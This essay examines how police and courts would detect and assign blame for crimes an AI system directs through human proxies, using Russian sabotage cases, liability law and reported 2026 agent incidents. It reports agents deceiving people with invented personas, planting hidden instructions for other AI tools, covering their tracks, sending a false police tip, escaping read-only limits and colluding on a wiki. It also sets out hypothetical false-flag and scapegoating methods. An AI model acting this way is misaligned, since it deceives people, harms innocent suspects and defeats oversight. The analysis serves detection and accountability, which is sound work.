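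The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, found that incidents in the campaign rose 16% in the year to September 2026 and that arson attacks doubled to 14. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* reports that unskilled recruits are by far the largest group involved, and that some don't know what is in the packages they carry.

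### The Leyton warehouse fire

The best-documented case began in June 2023, when Dylan Earl joined a Telegram channel called AP Wagner Chat, which had 47 other members. Earl was a young cocaine dealer who lived with his parents in the English Midlands. Prigozhin had also run the Wagner Group, a mercenary company that the Russian leadership took over after its mutiny that month. Earl was soon in touch with an account called Privet Bot. At least eight advertisements on Grey Zone, a Wagner mouthpiece on Telegram with over 500,000 subscribers, invited people in Europe to write to the same account. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb described what followed in her sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025).

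Privet Bot offered Earl money for "missions". The first was to burn two units on an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, where firms shipped goods to Ukraine, including satellite equipment. Earl passed the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves, who had heard that the target was a "bad person", offered £20,000 to Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver. On the night of 20 March 2024, Rose lit the petrol while Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl. The fire caused about £1.3 million in damage and forced people out of nearby flats.

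Only Earl knew who the fire was for. Reeves found out afterwards and kept working with him. Mensah was also willing to consider another job once he knew the background, which suggests that his ignorance was convenient for the handlers but wasn't why he acted. He wanted money, though there is no evidence he received any. The handlers thought the arson was clumsy and refused to pay the full fee.

They then pointed Earl towards a Russian dissident's restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair. He was discussing arson, explosives and a kidnapping when the police arrested him on 10 April, three weeks after the fire. The judge didn't explain what had led the police to him. The Crown Prosecution Service otherwise relied on ordinary evidence, including CCTV, traffic cameras, phone analysis and a car registered to the driver, and police found videos of the fire on Earl's phone, according to LBC.

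At least one outsider could have warned them. Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in Wales, had part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the attack. He hoped to make money from the Mayfair job and told nobody. A paid proxy may well confide in people like Evans, who have their own crimes to hide from the police.

Earl's messages showed the link to Wagner. Privet Bot had asked him about bank accounts holding money for Ukraine and about frozen Russian assets. The choice of targets also suggested the link. Ten days after the London fire, somebody burned a warehouse in Spain belonging to one of the same firms.

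In October 2025, 19 months after the fire, the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in custody and Reeves to 12. Mensah, Rose and Asmena received between eight and ten years for the arson. She treated the fire as connected to terrorism even for these three, but gave that connection less weight because of their ignorance. She compared them to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case and takes the risk of what is inside. Whoever wrote as Privet Bot went unpunished, and the judge remarked that no Russian national "was exposed to discovery or capture."

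### When the principal is easier to name than the arsonist

A case in Warsaw went almost the opposite way to Leyton, which might suggest that police arrest the recruits first and then work upwards. In 2024, a fire destroyed nearly 1,400 shops at the Marywilska 44 shopping centre. After a year's investigation, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland knew for certain that the Russian secret services had ordered it. A court later convicted three Ukrainians who took part, but investigators still hadn't identified the person who lit the fire when 24sata's *Otkriven ruski plan za Europu* described the case in 2026.

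In January 2025 somebody burned a village supermarket in Estonia and then a Tallinn restaurant called Slava Ukraina ("Glory to Ukraine"). Only the restaurant had an obvious political meaning, so the crimes could have seemed unrelated. Investigators found that one Moldovan had organised both for Russian military intelligence, which had assigned him the supermarket as a test. Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?* reports that his cousin helped him burn the restaurant without knowing about the Russian connection. Police caught both men in Italy, and in July an Estonian court sentenced the organiser to six and a half years.

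The supermarket fire shows how a search for motives can fail even when the principal is human, because nobody in Moscow had a grievance against the shop. Investigators needed evidence about the man who set the fire and a second crime whose purpose they could recognise.

### Which trails an AI system would leave

The recruits would have left the same traces if an AI system had been writing to Earl as Privet Bot. Cameras would still have recorded Mensah, and the car would have had the same registered owner. The police could probably still have arrested all five arson defendants.

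Payments would also leave a trail, but a smaller one. Concord had to pay salaries and bonuses to a large staff, while an AI system might need to pay only the recruits. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency for the arson, which is a very small sum to follow across borders. RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) quotes Kinga Redlowska, a specialist in illicit finance, who warns that such money moves much faster than legal cooperation between countries.

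An AI system would also need email addresses, profiles and servers, as the agency did. If it registered them carelessly, investigators could discover that several supposedly separate people were one organiser. That would help them, though it might lead only to a rented server or a stolen identity.

The greatest loss to investigators would be the evidence that staff leave behind. Kaverzina wrote to her family, managers complained in writing that an account had too few posts attacking Clinton, and somebody used a placard to flatter the boss on his birthday. An AI system would have no family to write to and no obvious reason to mark its funder's birthday in public. Records of its own activity would be the nearest equivalent to the agency's files, but they would help only if somebody had kept them and thought to check them.

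A confession might also point to the wrong employer. Earl had never met his handlers, but he could name Wagner because Privet Bot advertised on a Wagner channel and the handlers wanted recruits who sympathised with Russia. An AI system could convince a recruit that he was working for someone else, and he would then sincerely give the police the wrong name.

Amateurs who know little do poor work, which is why Privet Bot complained about the fire, and an AI system would have the same problem. Poland's internal security agency reports that since 2024 Russia has been adding organised cells, with a preference for former soldiers, police officers and mercenaries. Such recruits are likely to ask more about the job and might be more useful witnesses.

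Arrests can stop a particular attack, as Earl's did in Mayfair, but they haven't stopped the campaign. The IISS expects arrests to remove intermediaries without deterring the services that hire them, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year*. An AI system could presumably replace its recruits as easily. But hiring strangers to commit arson is far from gaining power, and the institute judges that the sabotage has failed in its main purpose, since European governments haven't significantly reduced their military aid to Ukraine.

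### A suspect before the investigation began

In both campaigns, investigators suspected a rival state from early on. The FBI had been looking into Russian interference for nearly ten months when Mueller took over in May 2017. In the European campaign, Russia was at war with Ukraine and the targets were often helping Ukraine. Investigators mostly had to prove a suspicion they already had. Even with that advantage, German agencies recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025 and firmly attributed very few to the Kremlin.

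Nobody has a comparable list of likely arson targets for a misaligned AI system. If such a system hired people to damage a data centre, the police would reasonably suspect a business rival, a protest group or a foreign state.

The AI could also make investigators more likely to blame the wrong culprit. Suppose it posed as a Russian handler and had its recruits burn a warehouse full of aid for Ukraine before sending them to the data centre. The police would find a Telegram account, a cryptocurrency payment and young men who needed money. After 151 similar cases attributed to Russia, analysts would have good grounds for attributing these two to it as well. An intelligence service with sources in Moscow might find no sign that anyone there had ordered the fires, but it would struggle to tell whether its sources had missed the order. Russia already denies running any sabotage campaign, so another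 denial would persuade very few people.

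## Criminal investigation when no human planned the crime

Most detectives start a case with a victim, a scene and a long list of people who could have done it, rather than with a hostile state in mind. They shorten the list by asking who wanted it to happen. If a man dies of poison, they look at the partner he was about to sue before they look at the neighbour who only had a key. The motive doesn't prove that the partner did it, but it gives detectives a reason to request his phone records first.

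Courts distinguish intent, which is what a person meant to do, from motive, which is why she wanted to do it. A son who smothers his dying father out of pity intended to kill him, so English law treats this as murder despite his motive. An heir who is glad when his father accidentally falls downstairs has a motive but has committed no crime. For most serious offences, prosecutors have to prove intent or some other guilty state of mind, such as recklessness. They rarely have to prove motive, though juries like to know it.

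In an AI-directed campaign, detectives who look for a human motive may look in the wrong place, and the people they find may lack the intent that the offence requires.

### When nobody gains, and when the wrong person does

Suppose the port authority's archive burns down, destroying the only copies of the bids that its AI adviser couldn't edit. The adviser had sent one contractor to switch off the sprinklers for a test. It had also phoned a second contractor, imitating the facilities manager's voice, and told him to leave a heater running to dry a damp wall.

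If nobody profits from the fire, no suspect emerges. The investigators find an old heater, blame carelessness and recommend a better maintenance schedule.

But suppose the second contractor's brother owns the firm that wins the £200,000 repair contract. The detectives now have a man who was in the building, left the heater on and had a motive. The contractor says the facilities manager rang him. The manager truthfully denies it, so the contractor appears to be lying.

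Some invented figures show how strongly a motive can mislead detectives. Before they hear about the repair contract, they see a 90% chance that the fire was an accident, a 5% chance that the contractor started it for gain and a 5% chance that somebody else used him. If he did it for gain, there was perhaps a 50% chance that they would find a relative profiting from the repairs. Otherwise, there was a 2% chance that they would find one by coincidence. In the last column, a hidden planner instead always picks people who will profit, so that they attract the blame.

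| Explanation | Before | After, if the profit is a coincidence | After, if a planner picks people who will profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 90% | 41% | 19% |
| The contractor did it for gain | 5% | 57% | 27% |
| Somebody else used him | 5% | 2% | 54% |

In the middle column, the true explanation becomes even less likely than before. The last column is more encouraging, because detectives who know that a planner might choose scapegoats can treat a convenient motive as a warning sign. But few detectives would start by giving a hidden planner a probability as high as 5%. If they started at 0.1%, the probability would rise to only about 2%, even under the last column's assumption.

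Convicting the wrong person is probably a greater danger than leaving the case unsolved, because a conviction gives everyone a reason to stop looking, while an unsolved case can stay on file until somebody connects it to another one. It may also send an innocent person to prison. The investigation can also stop too early when the suspect is guilty of something, like the procurement manager who took a bribe. He would deserve his conviction, but the police could close the file without asking whether a human had bribed him.

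A reasonable counterargument is that the contractor and his lawyer have a strong motive to find out who made the call, and they might succeed. If nobody gains from the fire and it is taken for an accident, nobody has such a strong reason to investigate, and there may never be a criminal case. This could well be the more common failure. However, a contractor who can't afford experts may struggle to prove that a familiar voice was fake, and a guilty verdict would make people less likely to listen to him afterwards.

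### Innocent agents and lawful errands

Even if detectives find everybody who helped, they may not be able to charge anyone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that under English law, someone who intentionally encourages or helps another person to commit a crime can be charged as if they had committed it themselves, but only if they knew the essential facts that make it a crime.

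An innocent agent is a person used to commit an act without knowing the facts that make it a crime. English law treats the planner as having committed the crime. In the old case of *Saunders & Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child.

The rule transfers responsibility from the innocent person to the planner, so it fails if the planner is an AI. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), no legal system recognises an AI that hires people as a legal person. If an AI had planned the crime instead of the husband, the law would excuse the wife and have nobody else to hold responsible.

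Krook shows how a planner could keep its helpers innocent by splitting a terrorist attack into errands. One person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, and a third rents storage space. Two more find out where a big sporting event will take place and buy tickets. Each errand is legal, and none of the helpers knows about the attack. In his example a human user has tricked the AI into helping, so there is still someone to convict, but there might be no such person in a campaign directed by an AI.

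But the example stops before the hardest part, when someone has to build the bomb and take it to the stadium. It would be difficult to keep that person innocent. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse knew they were committing arson, so they would have been guilty whoever had written as Privet Bot. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty. Sellers can also notice some of the errands, since British law requires them to report suspicious purchases of certain explosive ingredients.

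A campaign for power may not need a violent last step. In the port case, the last step was an official signing a lease, which was lawful. Splitting up the work could therefore protect an AI system better in a campaign to control a port than in a plot to blow one up.

### Who would be liable

In Krook's misaligned-agent scenario, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and leaves it to work. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to establish a company and run meetings, and invents a fringe religion to inspire the members. The user comes back weeks later and is horrified.

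Krook concludes that the user isn't liable, because he didn't intend a crime, and neither is the developer, who didn't foresee one. The hired workers are liable only if they knew enough. But the user would be an obvious suspect, because the scheme was supposed to make him rich. His best defence would be a record of what he asked the agent to do.

This agent used illegal means, but it was still trying to do what its user wanted. If an AI system had aims of its own, detectives might find no user who stood to gain, or find one whose gain was a side effect.

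Krook's other four scenarios vary who gives the instructions. The AI agent is never liable, and the table shows his conclusions about everyone else.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User who wants a crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| User nobody can identify | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
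| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several AI agents working together | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

With the AI agent included, there are 20 combinations. Krook counts 1 with clear liability, 10 where liability depends on a state of mind or negligence, and 9 with no liability, and Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* reports the same totals. However, his separate tables and text contain 1 yes, 8 conditional answers, 2 "unlikely", 1 "very unlikely" and 8 noes. The totals agree if he counted the "unlikely" answers as conditional and the "very unlikely" answer as a no.

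The 9 in 20 figure also overstates the gap. Five of those nine are the AI agent, which is counted once in every scenario. Another is the unidentified user, who may well be guilty and would be liable if the police found him. A more useful measure would be how often no human could be convicted. That could happen in most of the scenarios if the workers were innocent, but it is most likely with a misaligned agent or an unidentified user, because a conviction then depends almost entirely on whether the workers are guilty.

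Krook warns that the police may have a strong incentive to pursue the workers in the unidentified-user scenario, since they are the only people anyone can find. He adds that a worker might be the best source of information, for instance if the agent told her it was departing from its user's instructions.

### A marketplace where AI agents can hire people

Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents hire strangers. An agent can post a job through a software connection, choose a worker and pay them. Krook quotes a listing in which an agent asked for someone to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

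Alexander Liteplo, a cryptocurrency software engineer, created RentAHuman. Soon after launch, the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active AI agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that number doesn't measure how many jobs people have done through the site.

The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services for $20 an hour and then for $5, and got no response. Futurism reports that he then applied for advertised tasks, including one that offered $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic. That task turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up. When he ignored the agent's follow-up, it sent ten more messages, some half an hour apart, and then started writing to his work email. An agent that behaved like this would make a poor conspirator.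 A few weeks later, the site seemed busier, but Futurism's *Liberation Day* found that the typical job was holding up a sign in public.

Two studies of the public listings give some idea of activity on the site, though neither set out to count real hirings. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings on 20 February. About 67% came through the ordinary website and 33% through software channels, which people can also use. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation. The posters had marked only 37 of the 303 jobs as completed, and 35 of those recorded no hired worker.

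*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examines 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Posters labelled as human listed 676 of the tasks, and posters labelled as agents or bots listed 72. The posters had already cancelled 404 of the tasks. So there is little evidence so far that AI agents are hiring people on a large scale.

Mehta and Deshkumar see suggestive evidence that agents used the site in ways their users hadn't expected or approved. For example, a coding assistant's account posted programming and design jobs, though they can't rule out that a person was behind it. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, in a listing that included the words "I need a body." They consider the listing consistent with a program having written it by itself, but that wouldn't show whether the program or a person came up with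 the idea of getting a body.

The site's labels for posters would not help a detective much to tell whether a human or an AI was behind a task. In February the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used software channels, but YeckehZaare cautions that the labels can't show who designed a task or benefited from it. A worker who told the police that a human had hired her might therefore be honestly mistaken.

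The worker could still tell the police a lot about herself. In May, 37% of the listings included a request for a photograph as proof, and 31% included a request for something that identified the worker. If a crime followed, the police might have her face, her location and a picture of the building but know almost nothing about who wanted the picture.

A few of the February jobs already looked like the errands Krook describes. Seven involved phoning a particular public library and sending the answers to an automated address. Another involved finding a named person in San Francisco and approaching them. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple filters, which flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with only one false alarm. That is good for such crude tools, but they wrote the filters after studying the same listings. Keywords would also probably miss a polite request to photograph a warehouse.

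### What a court made of a chatbot's encouragement

An AI system might not need to pay anyone if it could persuade someone who was already inclined to act. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had talked at length with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It called his plan "very wise" and told him he could carry it out.

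Krook thinks a human who said these things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. English courts don't require much encouragement. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal considered a husband who hears that somebody is going to kill his wife and answers "oh goody", which would be enough.

The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 accepted that the chatbot had influenced a vulnerable man. But he also noted that Chail had intended to kill before those conversations, as Help Net Security reports. He didn't decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the liability of the company behind it. The conversations mattered because they helped explain Chail, the only defendant.

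That was a sensible way to handle the case, since nothing suggests that Sarai had a plan. It probably agreed with him because companion chatbots tend to agree with their users. But a system that agrees with everybody could produce the same transcript as one that is steering one man towards murder. To tell them apart, investigators would have to see the system's conversations with other people, and they would have little reason to ask for them once they had a suspect with a crossbow and his own intent to use it.

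### Whom people blame when they know about the AI

If the police did trace a crime to an AI system, a jury would still have to decide how much to blame the human who carried it out. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments on how people assign such blame. Adults in Britain and the United States read a short story in which somebody hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome.

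The first experiment had 50 participants. In its scenario, a user asked an AI to make money quickly, and the AI decided by itself to hack a bank. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. The third, with 160 people, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a man did the hacking.

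| What happened in the story | Average blame for the man | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| He tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| He tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI wants power and decides to hack the bank for money | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells him to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells him to make money, and he chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

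The story in the fourth row comes closest to describing a proxy. It said a "rogue AI" wanted money for its own political campaign, and participants still blamed Brown much more than the AI. That is fair, because Brown knowingly robbed a bank. The result also suggests that a prosecutor could satisfy a jury by trying someone like Brown, without saying much about the AI. None of the stories had a deceived proxy, such as an official who signs a slanted assessment, so the experiments don't show whether people would blame her too.

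In the fifth experiment, participants blamed the man less for the same actions when the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When he had only asked for money, his average blame fell from 50 to 28. A defence lawyer might therefore help her client by describing a long chain of software between him and the crime.

In the fourth experiment, adding a negligent developer to the story also reduced the ratings for the user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. Participants saw the developer as an important cause even though it was far removed from the theft. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the idea that nobody will seem responsible when an AI acts on its own. These ratings out of 100 are decent evidence about public opinion, but they don't show how a court would rule, and the legal gap that Krook describes could remain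 even if everybody wanted to punish the developer.

A more important limit for detection is that every story began by stating what investigators had confirmed, including what the AI had done. The participants had to allocate blame, but they didn't have to work out what had happened.

### Proposed repairs

Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers when the danger is common knowledge. Strict liability means that prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty state of mind. He compares an AI agent to an escaped animal, because English law can make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the damage even if he wasn't careless. Krook acknowledges one difficulty, which is that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before.

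Strict liability for workers could also make a campaign harder to detect. Suppose a woman who rented a storage unit for a stranger sees the address on the news and realises what it was for. If she rang the police, she would be reporting her own offence, even though she hadn't known the purpose when she rented it. A defence for people who come forward promptly would help, but only if she knew about it and trusted it.

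A duty to take reasonable care would be fairer. Krook suggests that a worker should make checks before accepting something suspicious, such as a huge transfer of money. But a worker can only check what a marketplace lets her see, and on RentAHuman she couldn't reliably learn whether a person or a program had posted the job. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to disclose this, which would at least put the duty on a company that can see the accounts.

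Krook would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safety rules. The offence would cover some criminal users, but he acknowledges that it could also burden people who bypass the rules for research. It would not address a misaligned system that nobody had tampered with.

Developers could do more than workers to stop a campaign, because they can withdraw or retrain a model. Under ordinary negligence law, they may escape liability if they couldn't foresee the harm or if they followed accepted professional practice. Krook therefore suggests strict liability for harms that threaten a whole society, as with a chemical that leaks into the water supply. But strict liability could punish a developer that had taken every known precaution.

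A recklessness rule avoids that unfairness, but if guilt depends on what a developer knew, a developer that tests less may be harder to convict. Krook points to an Australian approach that treats a company's systems and practices as evidence of its state of mind. A court using it could count the lack of testing against the developer, instead of looking for one manager who had read a worrying report.

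Some scholars would punish the AI agent itself. Krook rejects this mainly because an agent can be copied or restarted under a new account, and because nobody knows what would count as a punishment for it.

Any of these laws might make people more careful, but prosecutors could use them against a developer only after finding out whose model was involved. In the archive fire, the police would have a contractor, a burnt heater and a record of a phone call.

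## Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents worked on real people

In the real incidents of 2026, investigators mostly had better records than that. AI agents lied to strangers, publicly attacked a programmer and sent the police a false tip, but several of them ran on computers whose owners could read what the agents had written. The agents seem to have been working on tasks people had given them, and nobody has shown that any of them sought lasting power, so none of these incidents was an AI-directed proxy campaign. The incidents are still useful evidence because some of the agents used methods that such a campaign would need, and because they show who noticed what the agents were doing.

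### A student and two programmers who didn't exist

In the last week of July, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for software projects to improve. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and hoped that visible work on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, would help him get one. On the page of a network scanning program called myNetwork, he saw that a user named miraholt31 had proposed a change containing hidden malware, and he posted a warning.

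Miraholt31 replied that the change was harmless. A second user, who went by Lena Brandt and claimed to be an engineer in Germany, agreed and pressed the program's maintainer to accept it. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He consulted Anthropic's chatbot Claude to confirm his suspicions, and then held firm. The maintainer eventually sided with him and rejected the change.

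Both accounts belonged to an AI agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The agent ran on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only invited organisations can use. Demir told his story to Reuters, which checked it against archived messages and emails. He had thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me", according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries the Reuters report.

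### The 19 actions

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking skills in which agents were given a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside simulated computer networks. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs went outside the test and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
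|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one Mythos 5 run in five contained such an action, but that rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort to get its code into myNetwork, and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

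The agent in the myNetwork case searched the internet for words connected with its challenge, found an unrelated project and apparently mistook it for part of the test. It then looked up the project's maintainers and wrote to them under invented names. It used a fake automated notice to tell the next AI agent that the change had been approved, and hid instructions where it expected other AI coding tools to read and obey them.

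After Demir's warning, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It replaced the malicious part with a new version while publicly claiming it had fixed an honest mistake, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. It also considered starting again under a new identity.

In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning about the second account. The agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated." When the comment appeared, miraholt31 thanked Brandt for the independent verification.

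The adviser in the port case invents people in much the same way. The maintainer would have been a deceived proxy if he had believed Brandt. The case also shows a weakness in two-person rules, since a second reviewer adds no protection if the first one invented her. MyNetwork was protected because Brandt could only comment, while the maintainer kept the power to accept the change.

In a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six internet services and put attack tools online, though the attack couldn't have worked as configured. Neither action involved any known attempt to deceive a person. During the run, it also passed four of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so an account that has passed one may not be run by a human.

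### How the attempt came to light

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The alert was triggered by the agent's use of Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, not by its lying. Anonymised traffic from a government test machine looks odd whatever it contains. If the agent had needed only an ordinary email account, the same monitoring might have missed it. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring found the traffic after the fact, and that a system built to monitor the test in real time could have intervened sooner.

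Demir and the maintainer had a different kind of evidence, the code itself. Reading code can expose an attack whatever the attacker's motive, and it did so here even though Demir would never have guessed the motive. He noticed the attack and the maintainer stopped it, but neither traced it, and as far as Demir knew, the attacker was a clever human hacker.

AISI could trace the attack because it was running the agent and had kept a record of its reasoning. Such a record can include details that few human conspirators write down, such as why they are waiting a few minutes before a friend speaks up for them. Outsiders had no access to it. If the same agent had been running on a rented server, GitHub could have suspended the accounts, as it later did, and the case would probably have ended there as a failed hack by unknown people.

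Claude's part in the incident is some evidence that one AI can sometimes check another. Anthropic made both the model behind the agent and the chatbot that Demir consulted. The chatbot could still help because Demir asked it a plain question about some code, and it wasn't trying to solve AISI's challenge. It would be a poor check if it shared the agent's aim, which is the possibility that worries Christiano.

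AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Demir's account supports this. He was a volunteer who was there by chance, and two confident replies made him doubt a correct judgment. An agent could have written ten replies almost as easily, though ten strangers defending one small change might have looked suspicious.

### How far the test explains the behaviour

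AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The agents didn't break out of anything, and nobody had told them to stay off the live internet or leave people alone. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

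In some of the runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and went beyond its scope anyway.

It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have concluded that the two developers were characters in the exercise. Lying to a character in a game is a much smaller fault than lying to a person, so what the agent believed matters a great deal for judging the model. It matters less for judging the safeguards, because the maintainer saw the same messages either way.

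This incident seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were stunts to show off powerful new products. AISI doesn't sell models, the report embarrassed it, and Reuters corroborated Demir's account. AISI also said it would work with METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, on an independent review.

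In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the phrase "going rogue": "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She considers the behaviour an example of an old kind of problem, in which a system finds a shortcut to its assigned goal, and says the phrase hides the human decisions that made the shortcut available. She is more worried about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm.

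Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, takes the same incidents as a sign that it is hard to stop agents from using methods their operators haven't authorised. Agents from several developers have done so repeatedly, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

Mitchell and Hobbhahn could both be right. Mitchell's point is strong against anyone who treats the myNetwork attack as a bid for power, because the agent was trying to solve a puzzle and would presumably have had no further use for the maintainer once it had the answer. Hobbhahn's point is about the agent's means, which included inventing Lena Brandt without being told to. If an agent will manipulate a stranger to finish an exercise, a system with larger aims wouldn't need a new skill to manipulate people in pursuit of those aims, although it would need to keep up the effort for far longer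 than a few days and choose its targets better.

### The programmer who turned down an agent's code

An earlier case also began with a refused contribution. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, turned down code from an AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him and accusing him of keeping AI contributors out. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack.

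Shambaugh could accept or refuse changes to software that many people use, so an AI system might well try to influence someone in his position. A maintainer who gave in to such an article would have been a coerced proxy, in a small way. Shambaugh easily noticed the pressure because the article was public and named him. A private threat would have been much harder for anyone else to see.

Tracing the attack to its source worked less well. Readers could see that an agent's account had published the article, but not whether a person had told it to. The operator's denial is weak evidence, since someone who had ordered the attack would also have had a reason to deny it.

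### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the Philadelphia police received a message through a website that collects information about unsolved killings. The sender recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page didn't describe a suspect, and the sender had left the name and contact fields blank.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the tip. It was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out sending a form.

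Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anybody, though Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the company may revise this view after more analysis. The interpretation is plausible, because a model that wanted to mislead detectives would probably have read the page more carefully and left a way to reply.

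The department's system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police haven't explained why it was flagged. The blank contact fields may have been enough to trigger the flag, and if so, a slightly better tip might have got through. A false witness with a name, a working email address and a description of a real man could have sent detectives towards an innocent suspect, much as the repair contract does in the archive fire.

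The spam filter stopped the tip, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company had found the submission on 28 September and ended the automated test responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists the tip with other cases in which the company's models had submitted forms they shouldn't have, exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions. Some involved government websites. Anthropic considers all of these much less serious than the hacking incidents it had disclosed in July and September, and says they had minimal real-world impact.

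The police objected that the model had presented made-up information as though it came from a person who knew something about a homicide, and they called the delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable."

### Eighteen thousand posts on a quiet wiki

Agents have also used other people's websites to reach each other. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, describes about 18,000 posts on a small German-language wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The wiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade.

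The agents answered questions by searching the web under time pressure, usually five questions per task. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes before the next, without knowing what it would be. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to it and used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

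The agents' first successful post was on 24 May. At first they mostly left lists of useful links, but from 16 June they wrote to each other directly and in much greater numbers. By 19 June, the wiki's administrator was deleting their pages. One agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ, so that it would last longer. The researchers also report that agents impersonated the site's moderators.

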